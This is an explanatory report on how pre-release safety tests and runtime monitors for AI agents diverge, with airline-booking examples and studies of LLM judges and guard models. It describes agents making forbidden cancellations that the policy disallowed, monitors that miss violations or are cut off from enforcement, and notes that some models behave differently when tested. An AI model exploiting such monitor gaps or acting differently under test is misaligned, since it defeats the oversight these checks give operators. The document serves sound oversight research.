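# Keeping Pre-Deployment Safety Tests and Runtime Monitors Consistent

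## What release tests and runtime monitors check, and how they come to disagree

Before releasing an AI system, developers usually run safety tests to help decide whether to ship it. After release, they usually run monitors, which are programs that watch the live system and report behaviour that breaks a rule. The tests and monitors often check the same requirement. For example, a company that forbids its customer-service agent to cancel bookings for strangers will want to test for that before launch and monitor for it afterwards. Different people then write the requirement separately for the tests and the monitor.

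A release test and a runtime monitor meant to enforce the same requirement can end up checking different things, a problem older than language models. *Lifelong Verification of Software Systems* (Colombo, Micallef and Pace) describes a division of labour in which a quality-assurance team tests the software while developers put runtime checks into the code. It warns that restating a plain-language requirement in a separate monitoring language gives "ample opportunity for error". Monitoring practice for AI systems is still unsettled. The US standards agency NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, reported repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor systems after deployment. One remedy is to maintain a single specification from which engineers derive both the test and the monitor.

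### The airline example

An airline might use a language model agent to chat with customers and call software tools, including one that cancels bookings. A rule forbids the agent from canceling a booking unless the customer is authenticated and the fare allows cancellation.

The rule is a simplified version of the policies in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Its airline policy permits a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The rule's phrase "the fare allows it" stands for these four conditions. The rule's authentication requirement resembles the benchmark's retail policy, which requires the agent to first find the customer's account by email address,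 or by name and zip code. The airline cancellation tool does not enforce the four conditions, so if the agent calls it when none of them holds, the booking is still cancelled.

### Properties, specifications and traces

The airline's rule is a safety property, a statement that some bad event never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a safety property exactly when every execution that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into an execution that satisfies it. This means the bad event happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it. For example, if the agent cancels a booking for an unauthenticated customer, it has violated the rule even if the customer logs in a minute later.

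A monitor can prove from a finite log that a safety property was violated. It can't do this for a requirement such as "the customer eventually receives the refund", however long the log is, because the money might still arrive later. Alpern and Schneider call such requirements liveness properties. Adding a deadline of seven business days turns this requirement into a safety property, because a log that reaches the eighth business day without a refund proves a violation.

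A trace is the finite record of events in one run. For the airline agent, it might contain the customer's messages, an account lookup, a successful authentication, a call to the cancellation tool and the resulting change in the bookings database. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, treats choosing which events to record as part of writing the specification, because no check can use an event that the trace omits.

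Bartocci and colleagues also separate a property from a specification. A property is the set of acceptable traces. A specification is the text or code that picks out that set, and many different specifications can pick out the same one. They note that when a specification is in English, it may be unclear which property it describes. For example, "the fare allows it" does not determine a set of traces until somebody decides whether a booking exactly 24 hours old still qualifies.

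### What a release test has and a monitor lacks

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, describes every test as having four parts: an input, the program under test, the program's output, and a test oracle that decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns false. To accept that answer, the oracle needs some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines the oracle as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false. The function is partial because it may give no verdict for some behaviour.

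A release test supplies both the inputs and the standard for judging the result. In *τ²-Bench*, a task writer fills a small database and writes a script for the customer. A second language model plays the customer from the script, instructed to reveal information gradually and invent nothing. One script describes a woman who wants the same flight as her booking of 10 May, will spend at most $500, and will drop her companion from the booking only if the price is above that. Because the task writer chose both the customer's goal and the contents of the database, they can work out what the database should contain when the conversation ends. The test can then be scored by comparing the final database with that answer.

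In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". They describe the technique as a kind of "passive testing", and as "testing forever" when the monitor stays in the finished system. A runtime monitor checks whatever customers bring rather than scripted conversations, so usually nobody has written down how a conversation should end, and the verdict has to come from the rule and the trace alone. A pass also means less than it does in a test. For a property of the form "this never happens", Leucker and Schallhart argue that the verdict on a trace with no violation so far should be "inconclusive", because the next event may be the violation.

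When no simple rule can decide a case, companies often use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether a transcript satisfies a written policy. Test oracles, monitors, classifiers and LLM judges are all evaluators, meaning that they return a verdict on behaviour. A runtime check that can also block an action is a live control. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) opens with a case very similar to the airline example. A customer asks for a cancellation that the policy does not permit, and the agent cancels anyway. The benchmark fails the episode because the final database differs from the prepared answer. An LLM judge that doesn't have that answer passes the episode because the conversation is polite and smooth.

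### A policy change that reaches only one check

In an invented example, an airline cuts its free-cancellation window from 24 hours to 12. The product team rewrites the policy text in the AI agent's prompt. The test engineers update the pass condition to match and add a test conversation about an 18-hour-old booking. The agent refuses to cancel it, all the tests pass, and the new version ships. But nobody tells the operations team, which owns the monitor, and the monitor's configuration file still sets the window at 24 hours.

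Three days later, an authenticated customer with an 18-hour-old economy ticket and no insurance insists that her confirmation email promised 24 hours to cancel. The agent gives in and cancels the ticket, which breaks the airline's current rule. The monitor records a pass because it checks the ticket's age against a 24-hour limit, and the release tests are passing too.

| Age of the booking when the agent cancels it | Release test (12-hour rule) | Runtime monitor (24-hour rule) |
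|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | pass | pass |
| 18 hours | fail | pass |
| 30 hours | fail | fail |

The middle row shows a divergence. The two checks diverge when T(w) ≠ M(w) for at least one possible trace w, where T(w) is the release test's verdict and M(w) is the monitor's. Divergence depends only on the checks, so this one began on the day the test engineers edited their file and would have existed even if the agent had never cancelled an 18-hour-old booking. It was silent because each check was consistent with its own version of the rule.

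If the airline had instead lengthened the window to 48 hours, the same oversight would have caused the monitor to flag legitimate cancellations, and someone would probably have investigated. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Tightening the rule left the monitor unsound, which produces no alarms, whereas loosening it would have left the monitor incomplete and caused false alarms. A team that waits for complaints about its monitor will therefore tend to find incompleteness and miss unsoundness.

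Soundness and completeness are measured against a true answer, which may not exist. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that the common assumption of a single correct oracle for a system is unreasonable, because engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. Two checks can therefore disagree without either being plainly wrong.

### Five forms of divergence

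The forms below need separate names because each calls for a different repair. The airline cases are again invented.

**The rule differs.** The 12-hour and 24-hour windows are the simplest case, with one number changed in one place. The rule can also differ without any edit, if two people read the same sentence differently. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found this in the *τ²-Bench* airline policy. Under one clause, customers cannot change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but under another, they can change the cabin class of any reservation. The text does not settle whether a customer may upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight. The benchmark's successor, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks without changing the policy text, and its maintainers allowed this workaround in one task but refused it in another. Translating a rule into code can add further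 differences. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), a language model turned a written project plan into a program that refuses out-of-order or cancelled steps, and any mistake in the translation passed uncorrected into the program's record of the task. A test suite will not reveal such a mistake unless one of its cases touches it.

**One check covers fewer paths.** Suppose the airline's agent has a rebooking tool that cancels the old reservation before creating a new one. The release test inspects the final database, so it detects a forbidden cancellation whichever tool the agent used. The monitor checks only calls to the cancellation tool, so it misses cancellations made through the rebooking tool. The test can also be the narrower check. Colombo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who tests a payment system with $1 transactions,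 assuming that whatever works for $1 works for any amount from $0.01 to $999.99. A monitor has to handle every amount that occurs, but the test doesn't record the engineer's assumption, so the monitor's author can't copy it from there.

**The two checks read different records.** Both may apply the same rule, that an authentication event must come before any cancellation. In the tests, simulated customers authenticate inside the chat, but real customers log in through the airline's app before the chat opens, and that login goes into a log the monitor does not read. The monitor then raises alarms about valid cancellations. The opposite error is harder to notice. If a log carries over a login from the previous person on a shared computer, the monitor passes a stranger's cancellation.

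Im documents a fault of this kind in a safeguard that checked an agent's proposed database changes. The safeguard worked from a digest of the last 20 messages, which shrank to eight if the digest ran past 6,000 characters. In one retail conversation, the customer authenticated near the start, outside those eight messages, so the safeguard treated the customer as unauthenticated and rejected legitimate requests. In another, the safeguard needed an order status that began at character 950 of a message, but the digest kept only the first 800 characters of each message. Extra events can be as harmful as missing ones. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that must turn red after green. If the log also records a pedestrian pressing the button in between, a check that requires red to be the very next event after green fails a light that worked correctly.

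**The judging model or its prompt differs.** Part of the fare rule needs judgment. The benchmark's insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons, and a customer writes that her daughter has a fever. The release test uses a large model with the full policy in its prompt. The monitor has to process every live conversation, so its owners chose a cheaper model and a two-line summary of the policy. One judge accepts the reason and the other does not, although both teams would say they check "the insurance condition". Im found that one strong judge passed six of eleven forbidden database changes when its prompt lacked the policy document, and none when the document was included.

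**The threshold differs.** An evaluator may return a number instead of a yes or no, such as an estimated probability that a cancellation broke the rule. Suppose the release test fails anything above 0.3, but the operations team can review only a few dozen alarms a day, so it sets the monitor to flag only scores above 0.8. A cancellation that scores 0.5 fails the test and passes the monitor, even though the model, prompt and record are the same. This form of divergence is the most likely to be deliberate, since missed violations and wasted review time matter to different degrees before and after launch. It is still a divergence, and someone who compares the two dashboards without knowing the thresholds will misread them.

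### When the checks match and the pass rates do not

If a monitor reports more violations than the tests did, that is only weak evidence that the two check different things, because the system may behave differently in deployment even when the checks are identical. Colombo and colleagues point out that real usage can differ significantly, or even completely, from the usage testers modelled. A tester's stand-in for an outside service may also respond differently from the service itself. The developer may have updated the model since the tests, and some models behave differently when they are being tested.

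Test sets are often unrepresentative on purpose. In its safety results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that it built one evaluation set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

A pass rate is an average over kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is, so the same agent and the same check can produce different rates in testing and in live use. As an invented example, suppose the airline agent correctly handles 99.5% of ordinary cancellation requests but only 80% of those in which the customer argues. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a pass rate of 0.5 × 99.5% + 0.5 × 80%, or about 89.8%. If customers argue in 2% of live conversations, the live rate is 0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 80%, or about 99.1%.

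Chance adds to the difference, because language-model agents can act differently each time they run the same task. Cao's audit ran every task four times per model, and on one airline task GPT-5 succeeded twice and failed twice. In a test set of 50 conversations, one result switching between pass and fail changes the pass rate by two percentage points.

Equal pass rates also don't show that a test and a monitor agree, because both can pass 99% of conversations while failing different ones. To distinguish divergence from changed behaviour, an engineer has to hold the behaviour fixed by running both checks on the same traces. Any trace that gets two different verdicts is a divergence. If the verdicts all match but the pass rates in release testing and production still differ, the cause is more likely to be the traffic, the agent or chance.

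The engineer can usually run the monitor over recorded test conversations, provided the test environment logs the events that the monitor reads. But the engineer often can't run the release test over live traffic, because its pass condition depends on an answer that someone prepared for each scripted customer. Even if the two checks agree on every trace in the sample, they may disagree on others. In the airline's case, every test conversation about the 18-hour-old booking ended in a refusal, so both checks would have agreed on all of them. Only a trace in which the agent cancelled that booking would have exposed the outdated 24-hour limit.

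## How often duplicated checks drift apart in ordinary software

Two checks of the same property drift apart when they agree at first but diverge after a later change, as the airline's release test and monitor did when the cancellation window changed. Other pairs disagree from the start because the people who wrote them understood the rule differently. To measure drift directly, a researcher would collect safety properties that have both a release test and a runtime monitor, compare the two checks at several dates, and count the pairs that stopped agreeing. Nobody appears to have published such a count, for language models or any other software.

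Researchers have counted inconsistencies in other things programmers write twice, such as copied code and validation rules. They have also found monitors in LLM software that ran normally but protected nothing, which is the closest evidence available.

### Monitors cut off from their evidence

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) looked for this fault in open-source frameworks for building LLM applications. One case was in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that filters model outputs. A pattern-matching detector correctly flagged a forbidden text, but no code connected the detector's result to the decision to block, so the text went out anyway. A later version added the connection.

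To confirm a case, Liao ran the versions of the software from just before and just after a public bug fix. Each run contained a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool, placed only where the fix had changed something. The case counted if the older version missed the marker and the newer one handled it correctly. Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 projects. In 14 of them, the fault reached an enforcement decision, such as blocking an output or interrupting a tool call. Liao also ran ordinary functional checks on five of the cases, and the checks passed despite the fault.

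This reference covers the same kinds of system, so the mechanism applies directly. A team that tested the NeMo detector by calling it in isolation would have passed it, because it gave the right answer.

The 18 cases don't give a rate. Liao chose cases that could be reproduced reliably and says they are not a prevalence sample. Two side checks come closer to one. A random batch of 55 merged code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later pass over 300 recently closed change proposals found one, with three candidates still unresolved. But both checks counted repairs, so they would miss a monitor that is still cut off from its evidence. None of the 18 cases shows a monitor that once worked and later stopped. In eight of them, the framework had started to support a new kind of input that the monitor did not yet cover.

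### Copied code

Researchers have studied copied code for longer. They call a set of near-identical passages in a program a clone group. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009) searched five working systems for clone groups and asked their developers about the differences between copies. Three were C# systems at the reinsurer Munich Re. The others were a 17-year-old Cobol system at a life insurer and an open-source Java program.

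For the C# and Java systems, the search tool looked for passages of at least ten statements that differed by no more than five edits. The researchers removed false matches by hand. Developers then judged whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault.

| | Clone groups | Share of all clone groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the five systems | 1,427 | 100% |
| Copies differ in some way | 724 | 51% |
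| Developers called the difference unintentional | 203 | 14% |
| Developers confirmed a fault | 107 | 7.5% |

Juergens and colleagues report the second row as 52%, the average of the five systems' percentages. They also report that 203 of the 724 inconsistent groups (28%) were unintentional. About half of those accidental differences were faults. Seventeen of the faults could crash the system or lose data, 44 caused other misbehaviour visible to users, and the remaining 46 had no visible effect. In one example, a developer had added a check for a missing value to one copy but not to the other, which could still crash.

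The published share of unintentional inconsistencies in the Cobol system, 10%, may be too low. It is the 15 groups listed as unintentional divided by all 151 inconsistent groups, but developers rated only 68 of those groups. If all 15 came from the rated sample, the share is 22%, much closer to the 29% to 37% in the other systems. This weakens one of Juergens and colleagues' explanations for the low figure, that Cobol maintainers routinely search for duplicates before they change anything. The totals in the table above are probably a little low too, because they include the unrated groups and because the researchers counted every doubtful case as intentional and harmless.

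These faults usually arise as the airline's did, when somebody corrects one copy without knowing about the other. Two features of the study suggest that a release test and a monitor would do worse. Copies of code are in the same language and look alike, so a text search can find them, whereas a test's pass condition and a monitor's configuration file may share only the number 24. The search tool also could not recognise copies that differed by more than a few edits, so it would have missed the worst drift.

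However, programmers often copy code in order to adapt it, whereas a test and a monitor of one property are supposed to keep the same meaning. The 51% is therefore weak evidence about safety checks, and the 14% is more relevant. Even the 14% only counts differences at one date, and Juergens and colleagues did not separate copies that drifted from copies that somebody altered while pasting them.

### Evidence that most differences do little harm

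Bettenburg, Shang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Inconsistent Changes to Code Clones at Release Level*, suspected that earlier work had exaggerated the danger of inconsistent changes by counting short-lived copies that never reached a user. They therefore compared only official releases of Apache Mina, a framework for network applications (22 releases), and the text editor jEdit (50 releases). After discarding false matches and layout changes, they found 458 changes that altered one copy but not another. Seven of these led to defects, 2 of 62 in Mina (3.2%) and 5 of 396 in jEdit (1.3%).

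These rates differ from those of Juergens and colleagues partly because one study counts changes and the other counts clone groups, which can each change many times. Suppose each edit to a rule has a 2% chance of missing the second copy. After 20 edits, the chance that at least one edit missed is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, if the edits are independent. So a low rate per change is compatible with a high rate per pair. The difference in units does not explain the whole gap, however. Bettenburg and colleagues found seven defects among about 1,100 clone groups that they followed across releases, which is still under 1% of groups, compared with 7.5% in the earlier study.

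How each study identified defects probably matters more. For each inconsistent change, Bettenburg and colleagues looked for a later release in which somebody made a similar change to the forgotten copy, then searched the project's records for a defect, so an inconsistency that nobody corrected could not count. They also left out two that looked like bugs because no bug report matched. Juergens and colleagues instead showed developers differences they might never have seen before. Their method is better for silent divergence, because nobody files a report about a fault that raises no alarm. The repair times also suggest this, since developers fixed five of the seven defects within about two months, but the other two lasted 321 and 530 days.

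Later industrial evidence is also fairly reassuring. Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, studied three Java systems at the German company TWT. Of 110 copies that developers had modified, 93 (85%) changed in the same commit as their counterparts. Only 10 of the 107 inconsistent clone groups (9%) had a documented fault. The paper gives this share as 17%, but that figure comes from dividing the 10 by all 58 clone groups with documented faults. As in the Bettenburg study, the count excludes undocumented faults.

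The differences among the three systems are more useful here than the average.

| System | Modified copies that changed together | Inconsistent groups with a documented fault | How the team dealt with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 7 of 21 | No check for copies when fixing bugs |
| B | 89% | 1 of 21 | A tool warned about duplicate code during development |
| C | 92% | 2 of 65 | No warnings during development, but shared ownership of the code and discussion before changes |

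The comparison covers only three systems, and system A released monthly while the others released about every three months, so the teams' habits may not be the whole cause. The pattern is still plausible, and an airline whose test engineers and operations staff never discuss a policy change most resembles system A.

Other studies also found that most inconsistencies are not accidental. Wagner and colleagues summarise a study of three open-source systems by Göde and Koschke, who found that 57% of changes to copies were consistent and only 15% seemed unintentionally inconsistent. Bettenburg and colleagues sorted long-lived copies by their apparent purpose. The largest class, 46% in Mina and 68% in jEdit, was code that somebody had copied to turn into something else, which largely explains why so many differences between copies are harmless. This offers little reassurance about safety checks,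 since few people write a monitor intending it to enforce a different rule from the test.

### Rules written in both the application and the database

Web applications often check the same rule twice on purpose. For example, the application checks that a username has at most 30 characters before saving it, and the database checks again. This is closer to a pre-deployment test and a runtime monitor than copied code is, because both halves are checks, and programmers write them in different places, with different tools, for the same data.

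In twelve popular open-source applications built with the web framework Ruby on Rails, 24% of the rules in the application code had no counterpart in the database. More than 4,000 database rules had no counterpart in the application. About a third of those gaps were harmless, because the framework or the database satisfied the rule automatically. Gaps in text-length rules were more harmful, because Rails gives a text column a default limit of 255 characters and many of the applications' own checks set no limit. A user who pasted in a long paragraph could therefore crash the page.

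In another 133 cases, the application and the database both had a rule, but the rules conflicted. For instance, the task manager Tracks allowed descriptions of 300 characters in its application code but only 255 in its database, which its developers confirmed was a bug. Roughly 1,290 application rules had a database counterpart, so about one in ten of these pairs conflicted.

Length limits conflicted much more often. Of the 218 in the applications, 88 (about 40%) conflicted with the database. Both ratios are rough because each divides one published total by another. In 84 of the 88 conflicts, the database had the looser limit. This is harmless as long as every value passes through the application first, but administrators sometimes edit the database directly.

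The 40% matters because so many safety rules contain a number. A limit can be 24 hours in one file and 12 in another, while a rule that a field must not be empty leaves little room for two versions. Limits also change. Nearly half of the versions of these applications changed at least one data rule, and more than a quarter of the changes tightened a rule on an existing field. The airline's monitor silently went out of date after this kind of tightening.

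The database figures are a poor guide to how long such a conflict would last. An application and its database process the same value within the same second, so some conflicts show up as a failed save. A release test and a monitor normally never process the same trace, and nothing fails when they disagree.

### Browser checks, server checks and features computed twice

A web form may check its contents in the browser, to give the user a quick answer, and again on the server, to enforce the rules even if the user bypasses the browser. Seven open-source Java applications had server checks on 404 form inputs. For 213 of these inputs (53%), the browser accepted text that the server would reject, because the browser had no check. Among the 191 inputs with a check on both sides, only two conflicted, or about 1%. In both, the server accepted text that the browser refused, which is dangerous because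 a user who bypasses the browser can submit that text.

All seven applications used frameworks in which a configuration file assigns checks to each input. That probably helped keep the duplicated checks consistent, so the 1% may be too low for rules that two teams write independently.

Mismatches look far more common in mobile apps, partly because the unit changes again, this time to whole apps. An app can contain many rules, and one mismatch was enough to count it. An automated analysis of 10,000 Android apps flagged 4,562 whose servers might accept input that the app refused. When researchers sent such input to the servers of 1,000 flagged apps, the servers of 926 accepted at least one input that the app refused. If the other flagged apps behaved the same way, about 42% of the 10,000 had at least one mismatch.

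One of these mismatches involved a shopping toolkit used in thousands of apps. The app refused any quantity below one, but the server accepted negative quantities because it used the same function to process returns. A customer who bypassed the app could bring the checkout total down to zero. Each check made sense for its intended job. An LLM agent's tools can have the same fault. For example, a refund tool might accept requests from staff that it should refuse from customers, and a monitor written with staff in mind would allow those requests from either group.

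Machine-learning engineers call a related fault training-serving skew. A feature is a value that a program computes from raw data and gives to a model, such as the number of bookings a customer cancelled in the last 30 days. Often one program computes it from stored history for training, and another computes it from live data once the model is in use. If the first counts calendar days and the second counts 24-hour periods, the live numbers mean something slightly different from those in the training data. The model's predictions then get worse, but nothing crashes to reveal the fault.

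Similarly, release tests run on stored data, while monitors run on live data. A monitor that is itself a trained classifier can have this skew directly, since it may have learned from complete transcripts but receive shortened ones in production. This is a mechanism to look for, but it doesn't provide another rate like those above.

### Guarantees that nobody checked in production

In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) examined 109 production failures in nine widely used systems, including distributed databases and file systems. In each failure, the system broke one of its guarantees but kept running without an error message. This problem is easy to mistake for drift. Such failures made up an average of 39% of the production failures they sampled.

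Of the 109 failures, 68% broke a guarantee that had existed since the system's first stable release. In 73%, at least one existing test covered the guarantee. The guarantees had mostly stayed the same, so the failures generally did not come from tests and systems slowly diverging in meaning. They happened because later code broke a guarantee or an old bug surfaced under unusual conditions, and nothing in production was checking the guarantees.

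ZooKeeper, a service that helps other programs coordinate, is supposed to delete temporary records when the client that created them disconnects. This guarantee dates from 2008, but users were still reporting violations ten years later. Lou and colleagues traced four of the violations to unrelated causes, including two operations that interfered with each other and a server clock that changed unexpectedly. Developers tended to write each new test around the bug they had just fixed, so the test did not check the guarantee in other circumstances. In a failure of the file system HDFS, a test already checked the right guarantee and would have exposed the bug if it had included one line of setup from another test.

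A missing monitor is an extreme case of a check that covers fewer paths, because in effect it passes everything. The study therefore shows how badly things can go when a property has only a release test, but not how often two existing checks disagree. The 73% also doesn't mean that tested guarantees usually fail, because Lou and colleagues started from failures and then looked for earlier tests.

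Other findings carry over better. In 86% of the failures, the broken guarantee was a safety property, so a monitor with the right log could have confirmed the violation. In 40%, the guarantee held at first and broke later, so a single check at the start would have missed it. In all 34 cases where users described how they found the problem, they had noticed something odd elsewhere, such as a strange log entry or an error in another request. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) later built runtime checkers from existing tests, and the checkers caught 15 of 20 such failures.

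### A working range

For someone who maintains safety checks, the most useful measure is the share of duplicated rules whose two copies unintentionally disagree at a given moment. Rough estimates from three of the sources above are about 1% for browser and server checks where both exist, about 10% for application and database rules, and 14% for copied code. The 10% may include some deliberate differences. At these rates, a company with 50 safety properties, each checked once before release and once after, would expect between zero and seven disagreeing pairs.

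That range is a starting guess for ordinary software, and the rate for release tests and monitors could be higher or lower. Separate teams, separate languages, the lack of any shared input, and rules that contain numbers should all raise it. A short list of safety properties that senior people frequently review should lower it. The studies behind these figures compared the two versions at a single date, so none of the figures is a yearly rate of drift. The studies also covered only rules that a program can decide exactly. When the evaluator is a language model, two checks can disagree even if nobody has edited either one.

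## How often evaluators of the same LLM behaviour disagree

Two programs that check a cancellation window are consistent if they contain the same number of hours. Such a strict standard is less useful for language models that judge transcripts, because nearly every pair will disagree on some transcript. How many transcripts they disagree on, and whether those include the dangerous ones, matters more.

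### A judge that agreed with itself but not with the benchmark

Im measured how well an LLM judge replaces the prepared answers that live conversations lack. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, worked through 90 *τ²-Bench* tasks, 50 for the airline and 40 for the retailer. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four safeguard settings, which gave 2,160 conversations, or episodes. Four evaluators then scored all of them:

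- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the prepared answer.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript and tool calls but sees neither the prepared answer nor the airline's or retailer's policy.
- A second judge differs only in having the full policy document in its prompt.
- A trace check, which uses no language model, compares whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) with whether a write happened.

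Im ran the first judge twice on every episode, and it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes (95% confidence interval 50% to 63%). The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

A team that tested this judge by running it twice would have found nothing wrong. The 98.2% agreement between runs is partly due to the high pass rate, since a judge that passes about 96% of cases will usually give the same verdict twice.

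The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand without seeing any evaluator's verdict. For each episode, they recorded whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. On task correctness, the benchmark matched the human labels 82% of the time, the trace check 77% and the judge 58%. The judge gave a pass where the humans gave a fail in about 40% of all episodes, and the reverse happened in about 2%.

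The benchmark can also miss policy violations, because it mostly checks the final state of the database. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the same airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct. This could happen if an agent skipped a required check but the customer qualified anyway.

### Forbidden writes and the effect of showing the judge the policy

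In 11 of the 120 hand-labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when it should have refused. Im gave these episodes to judges of different strengths, with and without the policy. The table also shows how many of the 55 fully correct episodes each evaluator marked as failures.

| Evaluator | Policy in prompt | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
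| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 0 | 40 |
| Trace check | not used | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | not used | 0 | 9 |

The judges in this table read complete transcripts. In the main experiment, Im shortened long transcripts, and GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes with or without the policy. Missing text therefore explains very little of the failure.

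The policy document made almost no difference to the two weaker judges, but GPT-5.6 Sol became much stricter with it. It caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes, and its agreement with the human labels on task correctness fell from 74% to 58%. An airline that used this judge as a monitor would get alarms on most of its properly handled conversations. Im tested only one vendor's judges with one basic prompt, so a different prompt might strike a better balance.

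The trace check caught all 11 because it ignores how the conversation sounds and fails any episode whose log contains a write when the task called for none. This perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the humans judged the decision wrong and the task had not called for a write. The trace check tests that second condition, so it could hardly have missed any.

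A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which the humans thought the agent made the wrong decision about writing. Benchmark scoring caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, the trace check caught 24, and GPT-4.1 mini caught between 6 and 9 depending on its input. In 25 of the 29 episodes the trace check missed, the task called for a write, but the agent wrote the wrong thing or wrote at the wrong time. For example, the trace check would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking, as long as the customer was entitled to cancel something.

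The trace check also depends on knowing whether each customer's request should lead to a write, and a live service lacks that information. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That would work for questions about baggage rules, which should never change a booking, but not for cancellations, where the answer depends on the fare, the booking's age and the customer's insurance. A live version would have to work out the answer from the airline's records each time.

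### Safeguards that blocked the wrong requests

Im used the same traces to test whether safeguards, which the study calls gates, reduced forbidden writes. The first setting had no gate. The second added a verifier, GPT-4.1 mini with the policy in its prompt, which recorded objections to a proposed write but let it proceed. The third sent the objection back to the agent for up to two revisions, then let the last version through. Only the fourth could block a write, by ending the episode if the revised version still failed.

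Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). They did so in 58 of the 300 airline episodes and two of the 240 retail episodes. The agents are models from April 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

The strongest safeguard setting produced no statistically significant change in either domain. The most encouraging result was for GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks, where 11 pairs of matching runs had a forbidden write only without safeguards and 4 had one only with them. The largest shift was for GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks, where results got worse with safeguards. There, 17 runs that passed the trace check without safeguards failed it with them, and only 4 improved. Both differences could be due to chance once Im corrected for making eight comparisons.

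The shortened digest described earlier, which hid evidence from the verifier, probably caused the retail result. About 59% of retail tool results exceeded the digest's limit for a single message, compared with 28% of airline ones, which fits the pattern. But Im traced the fault in only two episodes and did not repair the digest and rerun the experiment, so how much of the result it explains is unknown. A similar truncation fault affected the material prepared for the human labellers, but Im fixed it before they started.

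The benchmark scored both traced episodes as failures, but the judge passed them. A team relying on that judge would have missed the harm its own safeguard caused.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement makes evaluators look better than they are when violations are rare. Two judges that each flag a random 5% of responses will agree on 90.5% of them, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

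κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge flags something. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that illustrates this. The researchers trained a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They scored its answers with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. Guard models are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. To check whether their results depended on the choice of evaluator, the researchers scored 400 of the answers again with a judge based on a DeepSeek model.

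| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 | 338 |
| Total | 49 | 351 | 400 |

The two agreed on 36 + 325 = 361 answers, so pₒ = 361/400 = 0.9025. Llama Guard flagged 15.5% of the answers and the DeepSeek judge flagged 12.25%. If they had flagged independently, both would have said "unsafe" with probability 0.155 × 0.1225 ≈ 0.019, and both "safe" with probability 0.845 × 0.8775 ≈ 0.741. The sum gives pₑ ≈ 0.760, and therefore:

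κ ≈ (0.9025 − 0.760) / (1 − 0.760) ≈ 0.59

Corrected for chance, the 90% agreement becomes a moderate kappa. Neither number shows how many of one evaluator's flags the other missed, but the table does. The DeepSeek judge passed 26 (42%) of the 62 answers that Llama Guard called unsafe. If Llama Guard were the release test and the DeepSeek judge the monitor, the monitor would miss 42% of the answers that the test failed. Llama Guard passed 13 (27%) of the 49 answers that the DeepSeek judge flagged. Both evaluators flagged fewer than half of the 75 answers that at least one of them flagged.

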